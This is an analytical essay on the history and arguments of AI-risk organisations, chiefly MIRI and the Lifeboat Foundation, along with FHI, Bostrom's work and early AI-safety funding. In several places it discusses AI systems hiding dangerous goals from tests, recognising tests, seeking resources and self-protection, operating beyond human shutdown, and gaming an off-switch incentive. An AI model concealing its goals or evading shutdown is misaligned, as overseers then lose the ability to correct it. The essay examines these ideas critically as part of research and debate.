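Tests of today's systems give some evidence about that. Suppose we think an AI is equally likely to have dangerous or safe goals. A dangerous AI would misbehave in 20 per cent of tests, because it cannot yet hide its goals well, while a safe one would misbehave in 5 per cent through ordinary errors. One bad result should then raise our estimate of the probability that it is dangerous from 50 to 80 per cent, while one good result should lower it only to 46 per cent. So the theory is testable, at least while AI systems are too weak to hide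 their goals reliably. A single good result is weak evidence of safety, but a long run of them would add up and should count.

Critics have also attacked the comparison with evolution. The philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that AI developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in unusual situations and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Language models also learn from human writing, so they might pick up human values along with human knowledge.

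Yudkowsky and Soares answer that learning to predict what people say is different from wanting what people want, as a sober actor can convincingly play a drunk. They are right that learning the first does not guarantee the second. But evolution shows only that training can produce the wrong goals, not that it nearly always will when trainers are watching for mistakes. The premise is plausible enough to be alarming but far from certain.

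Ben Goertzel, once the Singularity Institute's director of research, doubts that a superintelligence would keep bad goals. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that it might well converge on compassionate values "even if it starts off kind of nasty". He added that he had tried to convince himself of this and had not quite managed it. Shapira objected that people and machines share one world, so one side may achieve its goals in ways that harm the other. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe, but his own uncertainty makes his hope a poor reason to take the risk.

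The claim that developers get only one chance is the most important one to test, because the value of everything people learn from weaker systems depends on it. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the claim made more sense when Yudkowsky expected a sudden intelligence explosion, because if AI improves gradually, researchers can study each system before they build a slightly stronger one. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't require a sudden jump, because there must still be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried.

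Harms is right, but the size of the step matters. An engineer who has watched 40-tonne lorries cross a bridge has good reason to trust it with a 45-tonne lorry, but much less reason to trust it with a 400-tonne one. Gradual progress would make success more likely, but it still wouldn't be safe to assume success, particularly if a stronger AI could recognise tests that a weaker one could not.

### How a halt might work

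MIRI's governance team has considered four ways for governments to respond to advanced AI, and concluded that only a worldwide halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under the proposal, countries would stop dangerous advances but keep using existing, safe AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone may use for training, track AI chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

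The limit is fairly practical to enforce because training needs a lot of hardware. A leading AI chip of 2022 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, a thousand chips take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, about half the usual outside estimate for GPT-4's training. A thousand chips cost tens of millions of dollars and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding them.

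But better methods reduce the hardware needed for training. If researchers cut it by two-thirds each year, after three years about 37 chips could do the work of a thousand, so the draft restricts research as well. Governments would find research much harder to check than training, since a few people can work on an algorithm in private. Vinge's argument that some country would cheat therefore applies more strongly to the ban on research than to the limit on training.

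In July 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a study of limits on the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, whereas using a finished model requires less exchange, so slow connections might prevent training but still allow use. In August the team looked at another weakness of limits on training, which is that developers can also improve a system's answers by giving it more computing power while it is in use.

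### Money and staff

MIRI has depended on a few large gifts, as the table shows.

| Years | Head of MIRI | Main known income |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Luke Muehlhauser, then Nate Soares from 2015 | $631,957 from the 2015 summer fundraiser; $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2017–2020 | Nate Soares | $3.75 million and $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy; gifts of cryptocurrency |
| 2021–2022 | Nate Soares | $25.6 million in 2021 |
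| 2023–2025 | Malo Bourgon | $1.9 million in 2023; $3.4 million from the December 2025 fundraiser |
| Early 2026 | Malo Bourgon | $12.9 million from two donors |

The 2015 total comes from Soares, who was then raising money from 263 donors. The 2021 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)* and is consistent with the large cryptocurrency donations that year from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and others. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue* takes the 2023 figure from a tax return. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so savings covered most of its spending in 2023. Its team was largest in 2020 and had shrunk by 2022.

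In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, bringing the total to a little over half of the $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Without any of this money, MIRI had expected to end 2025 with $10 million. Together with the donations, that would fund MIRI for just over three years at the $8 million it expected to spend in 2026.

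The 2026 budget also shows how much the institute has changed, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance. The communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and only a small amount of technical alignment work continued.

### MIRI's verdict on itself

MIRI wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem. In an October 2026 interview reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, Soares said there was a more than 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, though he did not think it inevitable. He would allow specialised AI for purposes such as cancer research. He also said he had not paid into his pension for a decade, so his fears long predate the current systems.

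MIRI now also runs a daily news service, AI StopWatch. In its latest updates, MIRI responds to calls within the AI industry for a slowdown and to a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. It also warns that agents may soon be able to operate without human help, so that nobody could simply shut them down. If that is right, governments have to build an off-switch in advance.

There is still little evidence that this campaign works. MIRI says that members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but private remarks are hard to check, and no government has agreed to a halt. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over organisations with clearer answers about their impact. The question is fair, although a treaty campaign could appear to be failing until shortly before it succeeded.

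MIRI is harder on its earlier work. It says it was the first organisation to treat the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem and was central to building the field, but that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". The claim to be first is reasonable, since few others took the problem seriously in the early 2000s. The admission of failure is also accurate for MIRI's own plan, because it never produced the theory it set out to find. MIRI also says that extinction is now the default outcome, but this is a forecast, and MIRI's failure to solve alignment is only weak evidence for it. Most people in the field MIRI helped create now study trained neural networks directly, which MIRI barely attempted before 2017, and they may learn things that MIRI's mathematics could not show.

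## What is the Lifeboat Foundation, and what has it done?

The Lifeboat Foundation is a non-profit organisation in Gardnerville, Nevada. MIRI has concentrated on one danger, but the foundation tries to cover nearly all of them, from engineered viruses and asteroids to hostile AI and particle accelerator accidents. Eric Klien founded it in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and is still its president. Monoskop's *Lifeboat Foundation* gives 2009 as the founding year, which must be wrong because the foundation was already launching programmes in 2006.

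Klien made his money from shares and internet businesses. According to *Eric Klien*, the Lifeboat Foundation's official biography of him, he sold his interest in an online matchmaking service to Match.com, then ran a web hosting company until October 2005, when he sold it and began working for the foundation full-time. In 1993 he had started the Atlantis Project, a plan for an independent city floating in the Caribbean. Nobody built the city, but the foundation's plans for space also included escaping to a new settlement.

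The foundation's stated mission is to encourage scientific progress while helping humanity survive existential risks and the misuse of powerful technologies "as we move towards the Singularity". Klien described his purpose differently in an August 2007 guest post on the blog *Atlas Shrugs*. He wrote that a "Religion of Science" would soon be capable of mass killing, and that no civilisation elsewhere in the universe had survived it. He called the foundation's language about encouraging science a "Trojan Horse meme", which he hoped would attract enough resources to save at least some people.

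### Can defence outrun attack?

The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* justifies the foundation's work by arguing that destruction is becoming easier, and that a small group, or even one person, may soon be able to kill millions of people with an engineered virus. The foundation thinks slowing dangerous technologies down is usually not feasible, so it wants to speed up the technologies that defend against them.

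It makes an exception for what it calls relinquishment, which means giving up a dangerous capability or keeping the knowledge of it private. For example, it objected when the US government published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online, and it supports the American programme that helped former Soviet states get rid of weapons. Relinquishment is fairly easy in these cases, because a government can withhold a file and inspectors can count missiles. The foundation does not suggest relinquishing AI.

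The strategy makes sense for defences that are useless as weapons, such as air filters. But attack and defence often use the same knowledge. Scientists reconstructed the 1918 virus partly to learn how to protect people from similar viruses, so the genome that the foundation wanted to withhold could also help produce the vaccines it wanted to speed up. Carl Sagan, whom the foundation quotes in support of its mission, warned in the 1990s that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

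In a proposal for bunkers, the foundation's spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, argues that simple measures, such as strengthening hospitals, could reduce deaths from nuclear weapons, hurricanes and earthquakes by a factor of 10 to 50, and that better technology could reduce them by a factor of more than 1,000. But he acknowledges that the same kind of technology will help attackers, because nanofactories, hypothetical machines that build products atom by atom, "could make a lot of nukes".

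If nanofactories let attackers make a thousand times as many bombs, shelters would have to cut the deaths from each bomb a thousandfold to keep the total the same. If shelters cut those deaths only fiftyfold, twenty times as many people would die as before. Speeding up technology therefore makes people safer only if it helps defenders more than attackers, and the foundation does not explain how to tell in advance which research will do that.

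### Shields and preservers

The foundation calls most of its programmes either "shields", which should prevent a catastrophe, or "preservers", which should help civilisation survive one. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) reports that it launched four in August 2006 and planned 11 more, including an AntimatterShield. By January 2026 the home page of the Lifeboat Foundation listed 12 current programmes. These are some of them:

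| Programme | Danger | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| BioShield | Engineered viruses and pandemics | A $100 billion programme to develop defences faster |
| NanoShield | Weapons made with nanotechnology | A network of sensors and machines that works like an immune system |
| AsteroidShield | Asteroid and comet strikes | Find dangerous objects early and change their orbits |
| SecurityPreserver | Terrorist attacks | Surveillance, by authorities and by ordinary people, to catch attackers early |
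| Space Habitats | Failure of the other programmes | Self-sufficient settlements away from Earth |

Most of these programmes are mainly documents on a website that invite readers to email suggestions. In *Lifeboat Foundation InternetShield*, Akman, Tallinn and Werbos describe six types of attack on the internet and look for ways to prevent them or limit the damage. The journalist Ashlee Vance wrote in 2011 that it was unclear how far along any of the foundation's projects were. Protos later reported in *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* that the foundation had not publicly shared any proof that it was developing the shields.

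NanoShield is the most ambitious. It is mainly meant to stop "grey goo", tiny machines that would make copies of themselves out of living things until little of the biosphere was left. The foundation wants other machines to detect and stop them everywhere on Earth, which would require a shield nearly as widespread and powerful as the goo. It admits that the shield's owners could use it to oppress people, and that a software fault or a hacker could turn it against everyone.

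Early versions of the website went further. In *lifeboat foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, Salsbury liked the idea of moving into space but called the language "alarmist", and quoted a claim that grey goo was "inevitable". He was an associate of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The FAQ is now milder, and says that engineers could easily avoid making goo by accident and that the greater danger is somebody making it on purpose, as people do with computer viruses.

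The FAQ also says that an arms race in nanotechnology might become possible by 2020 or sooner, and that robotics, in which it includes AI, could become dangerous as early as 2035. So far the order looks wrong, since nobody has built a nanofactory and AI has advanced very quickly. The foundation was also too hopeful in supporting a plan to alter an asteroid's orbit by 2015. NASA first altered one in September 2022.

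### What AIShield recommends

*Lifeboat Foundation AIShield*, written by Bach, Berleant and Potapov with help from other advisers, sets out the foundation's position on AI. It defines Friendly AI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would have "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". This definition concerns only the results, whereas Yudkowsky's concerned the machine's goals and whether they would remain benevolent. Under the AIShield definition, an AGI that did good by accident would count as Friendly, and nobody could be sure whether a machine was Friendly until they had seen what it did.

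Bach and his co-authors support MIRI's Friendly AI proposal and say a key element is to build machines with empathy, "so they feel our pain and share our hopes". They also argue that a machine is unlikely to rebel as robots do in films, because aggression and jealousy are products of human evolution and designers would have no reason to include such "pointless and dangerous features". These arguments are hard to reconcile because empathy also evolved, and designers who got it by copying human minds might copy the aggression too. Bach and his co-authors accept that simulated brains could go rogue, but they do not discuss machines, such as language models, that learn from human writing, which contains plenty of jealousy.

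Empathy would not guarantee good behaviour either. A machine that suffered whenever people suffered could end its own pain by sedating everybody.

Bach and colleagues are better on unintended consequences. An AGI with the goal of eradicating malaria, they write, might eradicate all mammals rather than invent a drug or control mosquitoes, as people would expect. Even an AGI that made no such mistakes could do harm by obeying too well. If Plato had owned one, they suggest, he would have told it to create his ideal society and maintain it forever, and there would have been no social progress since. Like MIRI, they expect almost any goal to lead a machine to gather resources.

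They call this the most important way an AGI could do harm. Yet they say the main focus today should be on people who deliberately give an AGI malevolent goals, because Elon Musk and others have already drawn attention to the danger of a rogue AGI. They compare this with Y2K, when public worry helped to prevent computer failures at the start of 2000. The comparison is weak because nobody has a list of corrections for an AGI, whereas programmers knew that many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers could find and correct them.

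The document also lists many other possible catastrophes. For example, people might prefer robots to each other and stop having children, or robots might remove the oxygen from the air because it is bad for them. Bach and colleagues say nobody can assign probabilities to such events, because our models of the world will stop working after the Singularity. They conclude that we should identify every danger we can and protect ourselves against it. But money is limited, so somebody has to choose between studying badly designed goals and protecting the oxygen supply, which requires at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely.

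Some of the recommendations are specific enough to act on:

- **Give AGIs equal rights.** Bach and colleagues argue that machines which we treat as slaves will be less inclined to respect our rights once they overtake us. This assumes that machines will return favours and resent insults, which are human habits of the kind they expect machines to lack. It would also need new laws, and a program with one vote could copy itself and have a million.
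- **Check advanced AIs for signs of self-awareness.** AI companies can easily do this. But a language model learns from the writing of people who describe themselves as self-aware, so whatever it replies is weak evidence.
- **Treat animals better, to set machines an example.** Anyone can do this by refusing to buy food from factory farms. It would be good for the animals whether or not any machine noticed.

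AIShield also encourages people to donate towards Friendly AI. The foundation's home page still endorsed MIRI's proposal in January 2026, although by then MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide halt and was doing little technical research any more. A donor who followed the advice and gave to MIRI would mostly fund a campaign that AIShield does not mention.

In a mission statement reproduced by LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations, the foundation also once claimed that it "is working on a prototype Friendly AI". It does not seem to have released one.

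### What three thousand advisers do

According to his biography, Klien believes in gathering the largest collection of the best people he can find. The scientific advisory board had 221 members in October 2006, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* from that year. The foundation now claims more than 3,000 members across all its boards, including five Nobel laureates, two of whom have died. Three won for economics, one for medicine and one for literature.

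The Lifeboat Foundation describes its boards as a think tank that "provides action as well as words". It says that members have written reports and books, made videos, organised events, given money and advised on subjects from grant proposals to web design. Members did write AIShield and InternetShield, but the foundation does not say how many of the 3,000 members take part. Its mailing list for members of all the boards showed only 40 conversations, though many boards also have their own lists.

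Most members seem to join to show support. The University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation* reports that the foundation invited Munthe, a philosopher, as an expert on ethics, and names Peter Singer as another member. The university presumably considered the appointment respectable, since it announced it. But Protos found the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on the list of advisers, so a place on it is little evidence of good character. Sonia Arrison, a writer who was also an adviser, told the *New York Times* in 2010 that the foundation was "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

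### Awards, an ark and a little research

Each year the foundation gives its Guardian Award to a scientist or public figure who has warned of future dangers and encouraged people to prevent them. The Millennium Project's *Lifeboat Foundation Guardian Award 2022 shared by Glenn and Zelenskyy* (2023) reports that its own chief executive, Jerome Glenn, shared the prize with the president of Ukraine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and his former student Ilya Sutskever received the 2023 award. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *2023 Guardian Award* (2023), both had accepted financial losses because they were worried about AI.

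The next winners were the inventor Steve Mann and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. The Lifeboat Foundation noted in its announcement, *2024 Guardian Award Winners bring Sousveillance and Ethical Gene Editing to Humanity* (2024), that Hinton had won a Nobel prize within a year of winning its Guardian Award, though the Nobel was for research he had done decades earlier. Giving the award to people who are already famous probably helps the foundation's reputation more than theirs.

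In December 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) chose Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence. Its press release said "As the Singularity begins", and a blog post said that the Singularity "has begun". Neither defines "Singularity". AIShield uses it to mean a change after which we can only guess what will happen. But the press release also repeats Yampolskiy's forecast that AI will have a major impact on society within two years, which could easily happen without a Singularity.

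The foundation also publishes a blog and books, including *Visions of the Future*, a collection of essays and science fiction. In 2007 it absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which wanted to keep a record of human knowledge on the Moon. The foundation says it has begun designing Ark I, a self-sustaining space habitat. In its FAQ, it promises lotteries and "lifeboat scholarships" for people who cannot afford a place.

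The FAQ argues that Earth would need security six million times as strict as a space colony's to have the same chance of survival, because it has so many more people. With about six billion people on Earth, this implies a colony of about a thousand. But if everybody moved to such colonies, there would still be six billion possible attackers. Colonies would instead help because one attack could destroy only one of them. If ten colonies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But a hostile superintelligence could follow people into space, so the risks would not be independent.

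There is little sign that the foundation has paid for much scientific research. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a fund whose first goal was to pay the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas for a study of grey goo. Freitas had preliminary evidence that building diamond atom by atom might be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures for microscopic goo to threaten humanity. The study was a good choice because a clear result could have shown that one of the foundation's main fears was mistaken. However, the announcement shows only that the foundation planned to fund the study, which does not seem to have appeared. In 2018 the foundation did pay to fly experiments for schools on a high-altitude glider.

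### Where did the money go?

Vance reported in December 2011 that the foundation had raised more than $500,000 in total and spent most of it on conferences and papers. The foundation does not seem to have published detailed accounts since. The Lifeboat Foundation that Cause IQ lists in Chicago, formed in 1998, was a different charity.

The foundation raised more in Bitcoin. It set up what it called the world's first Bitcoin endowment fund, and listed 13 addresses that it said held 546.9 bitcoins. In *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?* (2021), the cryptocurrency news site Protos reported from the public record of transactions that the addresses had received 1,172.74 bitcoins, worth about $1.9 million when they arrived, but only 31.21 were left. The foundation had withdrawn the rest, worth about $2.89 million when withdrawn. Most went to exchanges, where people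 trade cryptocurrency, or to mixers, which hide where coins go.

This does not prove that anyone misused the money. A charity that wants to spend its bitcoins usually has to sell them on an exchange first, and if the foundation moved coins from one of its addresses to another, the total received would count them twice. But the foundation claimed to hold more than 17 times as many bitcoins as Protos found at the addresses. The only uses Protos could identify were buying equipment to produce more cryptocurrency and trading to diversify the fund.

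The foundation also lost its tax exemption for a time. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) page *Automatic revocation of exemption*, a charity automatically loses its exemption if it fails to file an annual return or notice for three years in a row. The foundation was exempt by 2006, but Protos found that it had missed three years and that the IRS had revoked its status in 2020. If its tax year ends in December, the third return was due that May, but the IRS moved such deadlines to 15 July because of the pandemic. The IRS's *Tax Exempt Organization Search Bulk Data Downloads* gives 15 July as the true revocation date for charities that the public list shows as losing their exemption between April and mid-July.

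A charity in this position cannot receive tax-deductible gifts, as the IRS's *What is the effect of automatic revocation on an organization?* explains. The foundation kept telling donors that their gifts were deductible. Whether or not this was deliberate, donors may have claimed deductions they were not entitled to.

The foundation now seems to have regained its tax exemption. Gudsy's charity directory entry, *Lifeboat Foundation*, describes it as exempt, with tax-deductible gifts and a ruling date of August 2024. A charity that was already exempt in 2006 would not normally have such a recent ruling unless it had applied again. Accounts that disagree about the foundation's tax status may therefore all have been correct when written.

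### Compared with the Singularity Institute

| | Singularity Institute (MIRI since 2013) | Lifeboat Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Founding aim | Bring about the Singularity by building a superhuman AI | Protect humanity from many existential risks |
| Method | A small team that wrote theory and now campaigns for a halt | A very large group of advisers who lend their names and suggest ideas |
| Staff | A paid team, with about seven people in communications in 2026 | A full-time president, who was seeking an "HQ Supervisor" in both 2021 and 2026 |
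| Money | Budget of $541,080 in 2009; planned spending of $8 million in 2026 | Over $500,000 raised by 2011; bitcoins worth about $1.9 million on arrival |
| Output | Papers, mathematical results, LessWrong and a bestselling book | Programme documents, books, a blog and an annual award |
| Traceable influence | Researchers and donors it recruited; discussion in a leading AI textbook | No clear example |

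Money explains only part of the difference. In 2009 the Singularity Institute was still a small charity, but it worked on one problem for years and its staff wrote things that other people could use or dispute. The Lifeboat Foundation spread a similar amount of money over a dozen dangers and relied on busy people to work on them in their spare time.

The two organisations also shared supporters, so it is easy to give the foundation too much credit. Jaan Tallinn, for example, helped write InternetShield and also helped raise money for the Singularity Institute.

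One advantage of the foundation's breadth was that it covered the danger from viruses years before Covid-19. It called for $100 billion to be spent on defences against them and mentioned new vaccine methods among the technologies to develop. But governments and drug companies produced the Covid-19 vaccines without any apparent help from BioShield.

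## How did the idea reach universities, funders, AI companies and governments?

The Lifeboat Foundation had little influence on later work on AI. The Singularity Institute had much more, mostly through people who already knew each other. In the 1990s Nick Bostrom, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians, and Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the speed explosion on the group's mailing list. Members of this small circle and people they persuaded later set up a university institute, directed large donations and helped to fund three leading AI companies.

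Other people had similar worries independently. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" closer. So if the founder of an AI company shares a worry with the institute, that is only weak evidence that the institute influenced him. His own account of where he got the idea, or a record of a meeting or payment, is much better evidence.

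### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford University more than £70 million, the largest gift it had ever received. According to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's history, which he admits is not impartial. FHI began with Bostrom and three other paid researchers. They spent much of their time on the ethics of improving human abilities, partly because the European Union would fund that work.

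Contact between the Singularity Institute and FHI is well documented. Sandberg counts *Overcoming Bias*, the blog Yudkowsky wrote for before he founded LessWrong, as one of FHI's early projects. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, and he and Bostrom later wrote a paper together. Ough interprets the paper as a symbol of the entry of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia.

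In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it took over the project. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011. The guests received an early draft of the book, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety, and Armstrong tested Kurzweil's forecasts.

Oxford stopped FHI from hiring in late 2020 and closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff blamed the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, and one administrator worked out that getting a single small grant into FHI's account had taken the equivalent of 308 emails. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, thought that being uncooperative had also badly harmed FHI. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996. By the time FHI closed, other institutes and AI companies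 had taken up the study of AI risk, so the field no longer depended on FHI.

### The sceptical panel

Most AI researchers were unconvinced when FHI began. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs.

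In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on how to check what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". One group suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

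Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons in their report, but they mentioned that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The panel may have judged mainly by how slowly the field was moving. Slow progress is a fair reason to think danger is distant, but it does not show that faster progress would be safe.

Progress then sped up. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, but that five years later a good fraction of researchers felt differently. He attributes this mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear. If he is right, the technology did more than the Singularity Institute to change his colleagues' minds. But he lists "Friendly AI by design" among his suggested safeguards and credits it to Stuart Russell, so at least Yudkowsky's term had reached leading AI researchers.

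When Horvitz and Selman republished the findings in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), a commentator predicted that more and more people would take up the subject, "mostly for happy reasons". More people did, but many of them took it up because they were worried.

### Cambridge and *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Huw Price has written that he met Jaan Tallinn in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, and that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

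Rees did not believe in the Singularity. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes an earlier book in which he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He could still support the centre because it studied many dangers, including engineered diseases, and because a small chance of catastrophe may be worth studying.

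Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than either institute to spread the argument. He mostly avoided the word "Singularity", which he thought had too many meanings and utopian associations. His case that a superintelligence might be dangerous depends largely on two claims that others had already made. Yudkowsky had argued that greater intelligence does not bring better goals, which Bostrom called the "orthogonality thesis". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described the tendency of machines with almost any goal to seek resources and protect themselves, which Bostrom called "instrumental convergence".

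Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that maximises the number of paperclips and turns the Earth into a factory. Limiting the goal does not necessarily help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If recounting raises its confidence from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, and it has no other goal, it has a reason to spend the whole planet's resources on counting.

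An off switch is also harder to design than it sounds. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on how much a machine should value being switched off. A machine that values it too little will resist, and one that values it too much will provoke people into switching it off. Suppose its designers make it indifferent by assigning 50 points both to being switched off and to carrying on safely. It can then take a gamble with an even chance of 100 points or nothing, and get itself switched off for 50 points if it loses. The gamble is worth (100 + 50)/2 = 75 points on average, so the machine will choose it over carrying on safely.

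These examples assume a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score. Burden et al. object that people do not behave like this, so human-level intelligence does not require it. Bostrom's examples show why nobody should build such a machine, but they do not show that every advanced AI will be one.

The book reached people the Singularity Institute had not. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the danger. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

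### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

The reception of *Superintelligence* also helped to change the mind of Holden Karnofsky, the Singularity Institute's most important critic. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) explains how he went from sceptic to advocate, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* does so at greater length. In 2012 he had noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's ideas. He guessed that the experts had strong objections they had not bothered to state, and that his own distinction between tools and agents might be one of them.

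Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues seemed uninterested in the danger but had no particular reason for dismissing it. When *Superintelligence* appeared, he expected experts to ignore or attack it. Instead, Russell agreed that the problem was real, the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and no AI researcher used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 finally convinced him that there was no established field of experts on the subject.

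This is a sensible way to reason. Suppose he was 80 per cent sure in 2012 that the experts had a strong objection. If they had one, there might be only a 10 per cent chance that it would stay hidden throughout the debate over a bestselling book. His confidence should then fall to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.29

However, learning that nobody has a good objection to an argument is not evidence for its premises. Karnofsky also had to judge for himself which objections were good, and he admits that he was growing more sympathetic to the institute's supporters at the time. Technical progress gave him a separate reason, because it made his 2012 alternative look less practical. Neural networks were hard to understand, and a popular method of training by trial and reward seemed better suited to building agents than tools.

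### Where the money went

Tallinn was also one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute, along with the physicist Max Tegmark, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute organised the Puerto Rico conference, and Musk then gave it $10 million for research. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each, so Musk's gift would have funded both for about five years.

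The Future of Life Institute asked for proposals on subjects that computer scientists already recognised, including verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validity (checking that a system that does so does not also do something unwanted). It also invited work on security, human control, law and economics. Applicants did not have to believe in a Singularity, which probably helped academics to take part. Open Philanthropy added money, and 37 projects received grants in the first round.

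| Year | Source | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | James Martin | Oxford University, with a small part for FHI | Over £70 million |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and other investors | Anthropic | $124 million |

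Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority, because he considered it important, neglected and reasonably tractable. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, according to a staff member in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

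Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant went to OpenAI, which received eight times as much in 2017 as MIRI did. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the main purpose was to gain influence through Karnofsky, who would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy expected that if very powerful AI arrived within about twenty years, a company at the front of the field would matter much more than groups that only studied the risks. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave outsiders good reason to want a second opinion on the grant.

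### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind has the clearest link to the Singularity Institute. Shane Legg had won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Hassabis has said in interviews that he and Legg wanted to meet Peter Thiel at the 2010 Summit, and that he caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first major investor, and Tallinn invested too. Legg shared the institute's fear of the technology he was building, and told an interviewer for LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

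Musk has said that he helped to start OpenAI in 2015 because he thought Google, which had bought DeepMind, was not taking the danger seriously enough. In a 2023 post on Twitter, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know how OpenAI started, but he was not involved in founding DeepMind. He was also teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks both companies should stop their work.

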